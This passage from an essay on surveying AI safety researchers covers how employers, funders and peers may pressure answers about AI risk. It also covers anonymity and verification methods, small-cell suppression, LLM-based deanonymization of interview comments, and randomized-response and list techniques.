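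A survey can test for this combination by asking about the danger and the employer separately. Someone who wants to promote her company would give a high probability of catastrophe and a high rating for the company's precautions. If Ruth answers 30 percent but calls the precautions poor, she is unlikely to be promoting her company. High answers to both questions don't prove dishonesty, since a person may join a company because she thinks the danger is great and that company handles it best.

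### Funders

A nonprofit researcher has no shares to lose, but her whole organization may depend on one donor. In June 2024 Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, called this reliance on one funder "a structural risk." He was announcing, in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), that Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, would leave several areas that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants.

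Habryka's organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, was among those affected. In the comments, he argued that Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions," and that AI risk was too complicated for a funder to decide which conclusions people could reach. He expected the decision to discourage careful thinking well beyond the projects that lost funding.

Moskovitz replied that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions." He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. Funders rarely admit this, but his admission doesn't independently confirm Habryka's account of how people felt. He was relying on that account, which he trusted more than his own because he didn't work in the office.

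Moskovitz objected when people described his motive as public relations. He felt responsible for whatever his money paid for, and didn't want to discover that he had financed a platform for somebody he loathed. He also said that his time, energy and political influence were more limited than his capital. Criticism from the people he funded had made him less open too. When commenters asked for details of particular decisions, he declined because he expected critics to use anything he disclosed to attack him further.

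Participants in that discussion disagreed even about how much resentment there was. One had never seen anybody except Habryka express frustration with Moskovitz. Another, describing the grantees' point of view, had heard a lot of frustration with Open Philanthropy over the years, and a lot of praise. A third passed on what staff had reportedly been told, but wouldn't name sources and wanted to remain anonymous. Complaints about a funder evidently circulate in private, where a newcomer or a survey organizer won't hear them.

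Habryka is an unusual witness because he had already lost the funding, which left him freer to speak but also gave him a grievance. A current grantee with the same complaint would have had more reason to stay quiet, and a contented one had little reason to join the argument. His statements are good evidence that the pressure exists, but they don't show how many researchers feel it.

Habryka repeated his criticism in a 2025 podcast episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. The hosts acknowledged that it was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response. One reader of the transcript called Habryka's complaints self-indulgent, told him to be discreet, and suggested that such behavior could explain why the funders had lost interest in Lightcone. Anyone else considering a public complaint could see that they might lose some of their peers' respect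 as well as a grant.

Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. One critic of Open Philanthropy had heard a few people complain that it made public advocacy for AI safety policies harder out of concern for how such policies might affect Anthropic. This is secondhand, and Muehlhauser's public statements contradict the idea that Open Philanthropy wanted its grantees to spare AI companies. He called the companies' safety precautions inadequate and said his grantees criticized the companies too rarely. He added that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with major premises of its work, including that AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. As evidence, he posted a list of examples of staff and grantees criticizing AI companies, though he later removed two Vox journalists from the list whom Open Philanthropy had never funded.

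Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with its critics, but his best guess was that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could still affect whether someone got a grant. If he is right on both points, an Open Philanthropy grantee can probably call Anthropic reckless without much fear, but might think twice before saying that Moskovitz has too much power over the field.

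Funding could also push risk estimates upward, since an organization whose staff called the risk tiny would struggle to justify its next grant. But Muehlhauser's grants to skeptics are evidence against this, and no public complaint about Good Ventures describes a researcher raising an estimate to please a donor.

Respondents may also hide their political views. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. An October 2025 update to *An update from Good Ventures* reported that the foundation had become open to a wider range of such work, and to research on digital minds. A conservative grantee who knows about the change has less reason to hide her politics than she had in 2024.

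Some people may also praise a funder for strategic reasons. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka claimed that many effective altruists strongly endorse Longview Philanthropy because they worry that its donors' money would otherwise not go to charity. He was guessing at other people's motives, but a survey organizer who asks grantees to rate funders should allow for such answers. An organizer who receives money from one of those funders should say so in the invitation and let someone else run any questions about that funder.

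### Peers

The field is small, so researchers hire, review and recommend one another, and many of them are friends. Someone with an unwelcome opinion can lose invitations, collaborators and a reputation for good judgment, which pushes her towards whatever her own circle believes.

People have reported such pressure in both directions. A LessWrong moderator who featured Soares's essay admitted that they had sometimes been more cautious about sharing their views than they now wished, partly because others had urged caution. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter felt social pressure to accept an argument by Soares, who is among the most pessimistic people in the field.

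In his reply to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Eli Tyre described an informal pressure on people who try to influence AI policy. He had talked to people in or near policy jobs while evaluating a grant. Nearly all worried that inexperienced newcomers would embarrass themselves in front of congressional staff, who would then dismiss similar proposals from established groups. Tyre guessed that people revealed less of what they believed so that colleagues wouldn't think them a liability. At least one person was an exception and wanted a new advocacy group to choose its own message. Tyre stressed that he had far less experience of government than the people he was criticizing.

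A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders shows how hard it is to separate peer pressure from real agreement. The organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed attendees before they met and published results from the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

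| Question | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

The first question combines two outcomes, so the 25 percent isn't an estimate of extinction alone. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

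The organizers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The strongest agreement was on scenarios in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on them, and the mean score was +0.78. Work on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, which has long been the field's central concern, scored −0.14.

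A critic in the comments objected that the organizers had invited people who already shared a cluster of beliefs, and had then given them a reading list with several widely read memos in which high-status members of the community promoted human takeover as a priority. The critic argued that polling the attendees and announcing that leaders agreed would mostly amplify existing voices, and estimated that the invitees represented about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

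An organizer conceded that the group was selected for concern about existential risk, which was the purpose of the event. The organizers highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of their original picks did poorly. The organizer thought many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but didn't have complete data. The organizer also said the survey's main lesson was how widely the leaders disagreed.

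Others thought the guest list was still too narrow. One commenter named five schools of thought, including MIRI's and that of academic machine learning, and suggested checking whether the organizers had invited each school's fiercest critics of the consensus. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. People who expect AGI to take a century are also less likely to become AI safety leaders. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the middle half of answers for a similar milestone, the full automation of work, ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

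Attendees could still answer candidly if they already feared a human takeover or if the memos convinced them. Their p(doom) answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, which suggests that nobody felt obliged to give an approved number. The agreement about human takeover is harder to interpret because it matches what the prominent memos recommended.

The organizers could learn more by comparing answers that arrived before and after the memos became available. If support for work on human takeover was equally high in both groups, the memos probably didn't create it. A difference would be harder to interpret, because it could come from persuasion, conformity or differences between early and late respondents. It would also help to know how many people refused to have their answers published, since someone with an embarrassing opinion could withhold consent.

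The low score for work on misaligned AI may simply reflect how respondents interpreted the question. The critic suspected that some asked for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and felt they had to cut something. Two people with identical views could then give opposite answers without hiding anything.

### The dispute over deliberate moderation

Fear is one reason for holding back. Some researchers and advocates also choose to sound moderate because they think it works, and several writers have accused them of dishonesty.

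Leahy and Alfour say they kept hearing the same reasoning. A person believes that AGI progress should stop but thinks a stop is politically impossible. She therefore promotes a weaker policy and keeps quiet about her real view, so that officials will take her seriously. She is worried about stepping outside what is often called the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers respectable.

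Leahy and Alfour call this lying, even if every sentence she says is true, because listeners predictably come away with false beliefs about what she thinks. They also argue that it is self-defeating, because if everyone who wants a stop keeps quiet, the few who speak look like extremists, which makes it riskier for the next person to join them. Their main example was support for responsible scaling policies, under which companies keep building stronger models but promise safeguards at each stage. They claimed that many supporters privately believed that AGI progress would already have stopped in a saner world, and that continuing carried more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

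Some of the accused said they held no such hidden belief. Greenblatt replied that many of them thought policies short of a pause could bring the risk below 10 percent. He himself thought that good scaling policies, required by a regulator, could reduce it to less than 5 percent. Paul Christiano, whom the essay had singled out for his silence, said he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult.

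Another commenter objected to the word "lying," arguing that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as she doesn't misrepresent her preference. Hubinger agreed that experts should say openly that AI could be catastrophic, but he didn't want to press them to endorse a pause, which he doubted would be good policy. He compared this with climate change, where he thought scientists had helped by saying the danger was real, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt the cause.

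Tyre took a position between the two sides. He thought many policy advocates worried more about AI taking over but talked about AI-designed bioweapons because officials found that danger easier to believe. He didn't consider this a lie, since the advocates did fear bioweapons and nobody has to volunteer every opinion. He would call it a lie if they understated their concern about a takeover when asked directly.

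This distinction matters for surveys because respondents face direct questions. An advocate who never mentions AI takeover in a Senate office might still report her true estimate of its probability on a questionnaire. Tyre feared that many would not, but said he had no specific evidence. Habryka offered the example of Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, who answered "I don't know" when asked at a Senate hearing how much risk AGI posed. Habryka thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs, though he wasn't sure he would call it lying. Hubinger found the answer disappointing but thought it a stretch to call it a lie. The answer could have been sincere, since a person can worry about a danger without knowing how large it is.

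Soares argued two years later that moderation also fails as a tactic. At one dinner he encouraged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps within three years. Soares also asked seven national security professionals to endorse his book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

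These stories show that some influential people will listen to a blunt warning, but Soares chose whom to approach and which dinner to describe, so we can't tell from them how most officials would react. He also reported that some members of Congress praised the book privately, but that none had been willing to endorse it publicly. Politicians apparently feel some of the same pressure as the researchers who advise them.

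Soares and his critics drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction and to include much stronger rules. One drafter, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry because it never explained the real danger. Buck Shlegeris, who like Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He thought officials had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved. One veto can't show who was right, and Soares admitted that he and his friend had each read it as support for what they already believed.

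Advocates can also sound moderate because they are uncertain. One participant in that discussion put the risk at about 25 percent and avoided saying simply that AI development should stop. They thought a movement to stop it could make many possible futures worse, much as Iranians who agreed that the Shah had to go did not all get the government they wanted. Yet the same person guessed that other people who sounded uncertain were mostly worried that their real position would be unwelcome. Readers can't tell from public statements which motive a speaker has, because someone who sincerely puts the risk at 25 percent can sound the same as someone who believes it is 60 percent and softens their answer.

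Muehlhauser similarly said that he differed from Yudkowsky mainly over how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology, and much less because of what is acceptable in polite company. His own reasoning led him to "probably everyone dies," but he was more agnostic after taking other people's views into account.

He also defended a division of labor. He wanted people who expected everyone to die to say so loudly and repeatedly, but he credited most of the concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes, to dozens of people who had worked behind the scenes for years. An official who negotiates export controls has no obvious need to announce her p(doom) at every meeting if someone else is making the public argument.

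Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, disputed the premise behind much of this caution. He argued that most policymakers and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Policy organizations behave as though their main task were to persuade skeptics, which is why they care so much about looking respectable. If he is right, they are hiding their views from people who may not object to them.

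A survey answer adjusted to influence readers isn't candid, even if the respondent is right about what will influence them. Ruth may be right that a senator would dismiss her if she said 20 percent, and she can reasonably choose to discuss bioweapons with him instead. But if she also writes 8 percent on an anonymous questionnaire because she expects the senator to read the results, she is answering strategically.

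## Promising anonymity and keeping the promise

A survey organizer can limit who is able to find out Ruth's answers, but can't change her pay or her friends' opinion of her. The organizer has to decide whether to know respondents' names, how to check where they work, which personal details to ask for, and what to publish.

### Anonymous or confidential

Organizers of a confidential survey know who gave which answer, and their promise not to reveal it may not hold up against a court order. If they had never held names, they couldn't be forced to hand them over. AIWI reports that OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofits that criticized it. According to The Information, an unnamed company sent a cease-and-desist letter to AIWI when it campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Neither report involves survey data, but both describe AI companies taking legal action against their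 critics.

Recent dismissals at OpenAI give staff a reason to worry about exposure. In autumn 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." They dispute this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. This account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Karl Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Koch founded AIWI and campaigns for whistleblowers, so he isn't neutral. Nobody has suggested that the three were fired over a survey, but their former colleagues may now hesitate to open a questionnaire from an outside safety group.

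Organizers of a confidential survey know the respondents' names, so they can delete duplicates, ask what a strange answer meant, and put the same question to the same people a year later. Confidentiality may be enough for a question about p(doom), which some researchers answer publicly under their own names. The case for anonymity is stronger for a question about whether Ruth's employer tests its models properly. Organizers who want to ask about both can use two unconnected questionnaires, one confidential and one anonymous.

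Many surveys described as anonymous are in fact confidential. If an organizer emails each person an individual link, the survey software can record which answers came from which link. That organizer should promise only confidentiality.

### Confirming where respondents work

If organizers don't know who is answering a survey, some of the answers may come from impostors. For example, *research request prestige tax quantifying epistemic silence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited junior staff at AI safety organizations to take a four-minute survey about self-censorship. A public invitation takes little time or money, but anyone who reads the forum can respond.

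This problem is harder for AIWI's 2026 survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Both the companies' defenders and their critics have a motive to submit fake answers. The questions cover barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns. The core questionnaire takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten.

AIWI tells respondents that it uses no cookies and doesn't track IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. Anyone who wants an interview can leave contact details, which AIWI stores separately from the answers. AIWI also advises people to use a personal device and a private network, and provides a code they can scan to switch from a work computer to a phone. This is good advice, because an employer may log the websites that staff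 visit on its laptops even if the survey software doesn't track them.

AIWI uses four checks to screen out impostors. Each could also cause trouble for a genuine employee.

| AIWI's check | Whom it may catch | Possible problem for a genuine employee |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits through "verified entry points" that give a first indication of where people work | Outsiders who come across the survey | AIWI may learn her employer even if she skips that question |
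| Monitors metadata on survey completion and odd navigation patterns | Bots and people who click at random | The time of her response could help identify her |
| Asks "trivial" questions that only staff could answer | Outsiders | Her answer may disclose nonpublic information |
| Removes conflicting answers afterwards | Careless impostors | She may have changed a detail to disguise herself |

The second check seems to conflict with AIWI's headline promise of "no metadata collection." AIWI may mean that it collects nothing about a person's device or connection and looks only at how she moves through the questionnaire. But it doesn't explain this, and the people most worried about tracking are the most likely to notice the conflict. The time of a response can also help identify who sent it. Suppose a recruiter messages Ruth at 2:00 and the only response that afternoon arrives at 2:12. Anyone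 who can see both times can guess that it is hers. AIWI could delete the time of day, keep only how long each person took, and tell respondents that it does this.

The entry points may also reveal respondents' employers. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Koch described an earlier survey for which AIWI sent a different link to staff at each company through its network, and later added a public call. He called the survey fully anonymous because AIWI collected no names, but using a company's link indicated where a respondent worked. If the 2026 entry points work the same way, AIWI should tell respondents that skipping the employer question doesn't hide their employer.

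The insider questions raise a legal problem. Only employees should be able to answer them, so the answers must be nonpublic, and William Saunders's broad definition would count even a meeting room's nickname as confidential. Cautious employees may leave the questions blank and be mistaken for impostors.

A safer method is to have one organization check employment and another run the survey:

1. The verifier confirms that each person works at an eligible company, for example by looking at a staff badge on a video call.
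2. It gives her a random single-use code from a shuffled batch, and records her name but not which code she received.
3. She enters the code in the survey, which accepts it once.
4. The survey organizer sees codes and answers but never learns the names.

This stops most impostors and duplicates. Even if both organizations handed over their files, nobody could use the codes to match names to answers. Ruth still has to tell the verifier that she intends to take part, and the verifier has to keep its promise not to record the codes. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature removes the need for that promise, because the verifier can approve a code without seeing it.

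Coventry University's ethics board approved the structure and questions of AIWI's survey, so a committee outside AIWI has considered the risks to participants. The approval doesn't prove that the sponsors are neutral. AIWI lists Dimitrios Kafteranis of Coventry as a partner in its campaign for published whistleblowing policies, and employees who dislike that campaign may be less inclined to take part.

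AIWI has said that it will publish a report on the 2026 survey, but none had appeared by early December. Koch gave some results from the earlier survey. About half of respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks, and more than 90 percent couldn't name an organization that supports whistleblowers. Every respondent doubted that the government would understand or act on a concern. Koch didn't say how many people had answered, so "every respondent" could mean ten people or a hundred. Some respondents came through AIWI's own network, so awareness of support organizations may be even lower among other staff.

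### Which personal details to collect

Removing names doesn't make a survey anonymous if the remaining details fit only one person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postal code, gender and date of birth together could single out about 87 percent of Americans. A survey of AI researchers can single people out with questions that are less personal than these, because so few people work in the field.

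Suppose 100 people at four invented companies state their employer, role, seniority and years of service. Each cell in this table shows how many people gave one combination of answers.

| Employer and role | Junior, under 2 years | Junior, 2–4 years | Junior, 5+ years | Senior, under 2 years | Senior, 2–4 years | Senior, 5+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, research | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
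| A, engineering | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, policy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, research | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B, engineering | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, policy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, research | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C, engineering | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D, research | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D, engineering | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
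| D, policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty-six of the 100 respondents are alone in their cell. If Ruth is a senior researcher who joined company C 18 months ago, she is one of them. If a dozen people at her company fit that description, a stranger couldn't tell which of them had answered. But a colleague who knows that only Ruth among them took the survey could find her answers immediately.

Organizers can merge categories, or they can suppress small cells, which means leaving them out of the published results. A common rule is to suppress any cell with fewer than five people.

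| Details published | Occupied cells | People alone in a cell | People left after suppressing cells below five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, role, seniority, years of service | 49 | 26 | 24 |
| Employer, role, seniority | 23 | 4 | 65 |
| Employer, seniority | 8 | 0 | 97 |
| Employer (C and D merged), seniority | 6 | 0 | 100 |

Suppression alone protects people but removes 76 of the 100 respondents. Those 76 include every senior person, because the four cells with at least five people are all junior. If senior staff are more worried than junior staff, as Samuel Marks of Anthropic has suggested, the published average would be too low even if everyone had answered candidly. If the organizers instead merge cells by dropping role and years of service and combining the two smallest companies, the smallest cell has ten people and they can publish everyone's answers.

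Merging categories before the survey opens is better than merging them afterwards, because nobody can leak or demand details that the organizers never collected. If the organizers don't plan to publish results by years of service, for example, they have little reason to ask about it.

### What to publish

Readers can sometimes work out a suppressed result by subtraction. Company D has seven junior respondents and three senior ones. Suppose the organizers hide the senior average but publish a mean p(doom) of 17 percent for all ten people and 11 percent for the juniors. All ten answers add up to 170 and the juniors' answers to 77, so the three seniors' answers add up to 93, an average of 31 percent. To protect the seniors, the organizers also have to withhold one of the other two figures.

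Even a large cell gives no protection if everyone in it gives the same answer. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research from 1 to 5. Three people rated the importance of the top area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, and their average was 5.00, so all three must have given it a 5. That rating is unlikely to embarrass anyone, but a similar table could end the careers of a company's three senior staff if it showed that they had all given its leaders the lowest score for honesty.

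Some organizers set a much higher minimum than five. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall et al., 2025) surveyed people in AI about how their employers treat them. It reported results only for groups of at least 30, or at least ten when dividing one employer's staff. Only Google DeepMind, Google and Apple had enough respondents for separate results. That standard would be hard to meet in a survey of technical safety staff, since OpenAI had only about 15 of them according to a 2025 count.

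Small numbers can end up in a report even with strict rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues mention that exactly one of the respondents who withheld their employer's name was aged 46 to 55. They don't link any answers to that person, so the risk is slight, but organizers should check the text of a report, as well as its tables, for small groups.

### Comments in respondents' own words

Written comments are harder to protect than ratings. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 anonymized interviews about how professionals use AI. A few weeks later, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available AI tools with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that could identify people in the same collection and users of the forum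 Hacker News. They compared its results to hours of work by a human investigator.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. AI safety researchers are probably easier to identify than most of the professionals in that collection, because many publish papers and argue about their work online.

Wen and Li had no list of the real interviewees' identities to check guesses against, so they also created 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people who had taken questions on Reddit. The best AI models named the right person in nearly half of them. In six of the setups with web search, 89 to 97 percent of the names the model gave with high confidence were correct, so someone using these tools could concentrate on the most likely matches. These people had a public presence, so the success rate would be lower for an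 employee who never writes online.

Deleting names from the text didn't help much. In a sample of interviews whose subjects models had been able to identify, at least one model still found the right person 85 percent of the time. Replacing revealing details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy by half.

An employer can also compare a comment with material that outsiders never see. AIWI, summarizing press reports from February 2026, says OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to trace who could have leaked information to journalists. A company could do the same with survey comments. If Ruth writes that "the March evaluation was a box-ticking exercise" and has used the same phrase in a work chat, such a tool might identify her in seconds.

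Organizers can collect comments on a separate form that isn't linked to the ratings, and publish a summary of the themes instead of the original comments. Summarizing removes characteristic phrases that could identify a respondent even after names are deleted.

### What respondents choose to withhold

Optional questions let respondents decide how much to trust the organizers. In the survey by Abdulsalam and colleagues, only 39 of the 796 people who gave complete responses, about 5 percent, declined to name their employer. They included about 4 percent of the academics (16 people) and 6 percent of the industry staff (23 people). The researchers took these low numbers as a sign of overall trust in the survey's anonymity, but thought employees of small startups needed more reassurance.

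That reading is reasonable for people who finished the survey. But 1,260 people had begun it, and anyone who distrusted it could have stopped early or never started. The organizers recruited heavily through groups for women, Black, Latino, queer and disabled people in AI, whose members may have trusted the organizers more than a stranger would. Some of the 39 may not have been hiding anything, since the count includes people who wrote "startup" instead of a company's name.

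People who name their employer may still not answer candidly about it. Someone at Google may name the company because thousands of others work there, but still soften her opinion of her manager. The questions were also about pay, belonging and misconduct, so the answers don't show whether Ruth would name her company next to a 20 percent p(doom). Organizers can learn more by comparing the answers of people who named their employer with those of people who didn't. Abdulsalam and colleagues did this for personal characteristics, and found that people who withheld details such as gender or race described their workplaces more favorably than those who gave them. The researchers suspected that many of the people who withheld details cared little about the topic and took the survey for the prize draw.

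### Whether assurances change answers

In experiments, people admit more when they are anonymous. Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The Impact of Anonymity on Responses to Sensitive Questions*, asked students about cheating that the researchers could confirm. Among students who had cheated, 74 percent of those who were anonymous admitted it, compared with 25 percent of those promised only confidentiality.

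Written assurances usually have smaller effects. In *Confidentiality Assurances and Response*, Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995) reviewed earlier experiments and found that promising confidentiality modestly improved responses to sensitive questions but made little difference on other questions. But in experiments reported in *Confidentiality Assurances in Surveys* (Singer, Hippler and Schwarz, 1992), people who received a longer assurance expected more threatening questions and were less willing to take part.

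Anonymity can also make people careless, because someone who will never have to account for an answer has less reason to think about it. *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three studies with college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led them to admit more unflattering things, but it consistently made their answers less accurate.

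These experiments mostly concern behavior that people want to hide, so researchers can often treat more admissions as a sign of more honesty. They can't assume that a higher p(doom) is more honest, though. If the average rises from 10 to 20 percent when answers are anonymous, people may have stopped hiding their fears, or they may have felt freer to exaggerate.

Evidence from machine learning researchers is also mixed. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,385 people involved in academic conferences, some of which publish anonymous reviews of submitted papers. About a third of reviewers feared that someone could identify them from a published review. Among the most fearful, 26 percent said they were less critical when a conference might publish their reviews, and 17 percent said they were more critical. Most reviewers reported no change.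 The survey doesn't prove that fear caused the softer reviews, because people were describing their own behavior and fearful reviewers may differ from the rest in other ways.

AIWI's survey page reassures employees at length, describing encryption, separate email addresses, secure messaging and an interview calendar that even its provider can't read. This may comfort an employee who is already worried, but one who expected a routine questionnaire may start to wonder whether taking part is risky. A sensible compromise is to state the protection in two sentences in the invitation and link to the technical details. Organizers can test whether a short assurance works better by sending it to a random half of invitees and a long one to the rest, then comparing how many respond and how many questions they skip.

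### What anonymity costs

Organizers of an anonymous survey can't easily tell whether one person has answered several times. Suppose 20 people at a company respond and one of them submits three extra copies. She accounts for four of the company's 23 responses, or 17 percent. Blocking repeat visits usually means recording a cookie or an IP address, which many anonymous surveys promise not to do. Abdulsalam and colleagues asked people with several employers to choose one or fill in the survey once for each, so the 796 responses may come from slightly fewer people.

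O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and received 53 anonymous responses, but acknowledged that recipients might have forwarded the survey to experts who weren't invited. If that happened, O'Brien and colleagues can't know exactly how many of the 515 replied.

The survey's organizers also couldn't check whether experts had favored their own research areas. They had mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area, and had asked them to rate only the areas they knew. This produced informed answers, but someone who called an area a good use of $10 million might have hoped to receive some of the money. Only three or four people rated the top-ranked area. If all of them worked on it, its rank might mostly reflect specialists' preference for their own field.

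Organizers can partly solve this without asking for names by adding a question to each rating, such as "Would you or your team be likely to benefit from more funding here?" They could then compare the ratings of people who say yes with those of people who say no. This works only with enough respondents. With three or four, the extra question would mainly make them easier to identify.

If nobody knows who answered, the organizers can't follow up. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 95 percent and calls her company's precautions excellent may have misread a scale, made a joke or expressed an unusual but sincere view, and the organizers can't ask her which. They also can't delete her answer if she later asks them to, because they can't tell which one is hers.

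Anonymity causes the most trouble in repeated surveys. If the median p(doom) at a company rises from 10 to 20 percent in a year, organizers can't tell from anonymous answers whether the same people became more worried or more worried people chose to answer. They can ask each respondent to invent a private code and enter it every time, which links her answers from different rounds without her name. But some people will forget their codes, and each new round adds details about the people who remember. If Ruth reports a promotion one year and a move to another company the next, her career history may identify her even though no single answer would.

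## Asking sensitive questions indirectly

Single-use codes and merged categories hide who gave an answer. If that protection fails, for example because a colleague recognizes a respondent from her job title, anyone with the file can read what she thinks. Indirect questioning still leaves doubt about her views, because it lets the organizers learn about a group from its answers without knowing for certain what any one member thinks.

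An employee of a frontier AI company who answers "yes" to "Do you think your employer should stop training larger models?" is rejecting the company's business plan. On a team where most people want to stop, the awkward answer might be "no." Suppose that 30 percent of staff would privately say "yes."

### Randomized response

The oldest method dates from 1965, when Warner, in *Randomized Response*, proposed letting chance decide which statement a person responds to. His respondents would use a spinner out of the interviewer's sight. Ruth can use two coins. She tosses them where nobody can see and reads one of two statements:

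- If at least one coin lands heads: "I think my employer should stop training larger models."
- If both land tails: "I do not think my employer should stop training larger models."

She reports "yes" if the statement is true of her and "no" if it is false. Nobody else knows which statement she read.

Let p be the probability of drawing the first statement (here 0.75), T the true share who want a stop, and L the share who say yes. People who want a stop say yes when they draw the first statement, and everyone else says yes when they draw the second. Therefore

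L = Tp + (1 − T)(1 − p)

and solving for T gives

T = (L + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

If 30 percent want a stop, about 40 percent will say yes. The organizers can then estimate the share who want a stop as (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.30. If p were 0.5 instead of 0.75, the answers would carry no information and the formula would divide by zero.

This protects Ruth only partly. Out of 100 people, an average of 40 say yes, and 22.5 of those want a stop, so if her yes leaks, the chance that she wants a stop rises from 30 to 56 percent. If she tosses the coins again in each of three yearly surveys and says yes every time, leaking all three answers raises it to 92 percent. She should use real coins, because survey software that picks the statement for her could record which one it picked.

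The coins make the estimate less precise. With n respondents, its variance is

T(1 − T)/n + p(1 − p)/[n(2p − 1)²].

The first term is the variance of a direct question, and the second is the variance the coins add. Here they are 0.21/n and 0.75/n, so most of the noise comes from the coins. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of their sum. Bensinger's 2021 survey had 44 respondents. With that many, the standard error is 14.8 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for a direct question, and a 95 percent confidence interval around an estimate of 30 percent would run from about 1 to 59 percent. With 400 respondents, the standard error falls to 4.9 points, which a direct question could match with about 90 respondents.

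Raising p to 0.9 would cut the standard error for 44 people to 8.9 points, but if a person's yes leaked, there would then be a 79 percent chance that the person wants a stop.

A noisy method can still be more accurate than a direct question if enough people answer the direct question falsely. Warner compared randomized response with direct questioning by adding each method's variance to the square of its bias. Suppose 30 percent of respondents want a stop, and all follow the coins honestly. With 44 respondents, the two methods are about equally accurate by that measure if nearly half of those who want a stop deny it when asked directly, so that the direct question gives 16 percent. With 400 respondents, randomized response becomes more accurate once about one in seven denies it.

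### List experiments

In a list experiment, respondents report only how many statements on a list are true of them. The organizers first split them at random into two groups. One group might see these four statements:

- I have a doctorate.
- I cycled to work this week.
- I joined my employer before 2025.
- I have written code today.

The other group sees the same four statements plus a fifth, "I think my employer should stop training larger models." If the first group's average count is 1.8 and the second's is 2.1, the difference of 0.3 implies that 30 percent agree with the fifth statement. The calculation assumes that everyone counts truthfully and that adding the fifth statement doesn't change how people respond to the other four.

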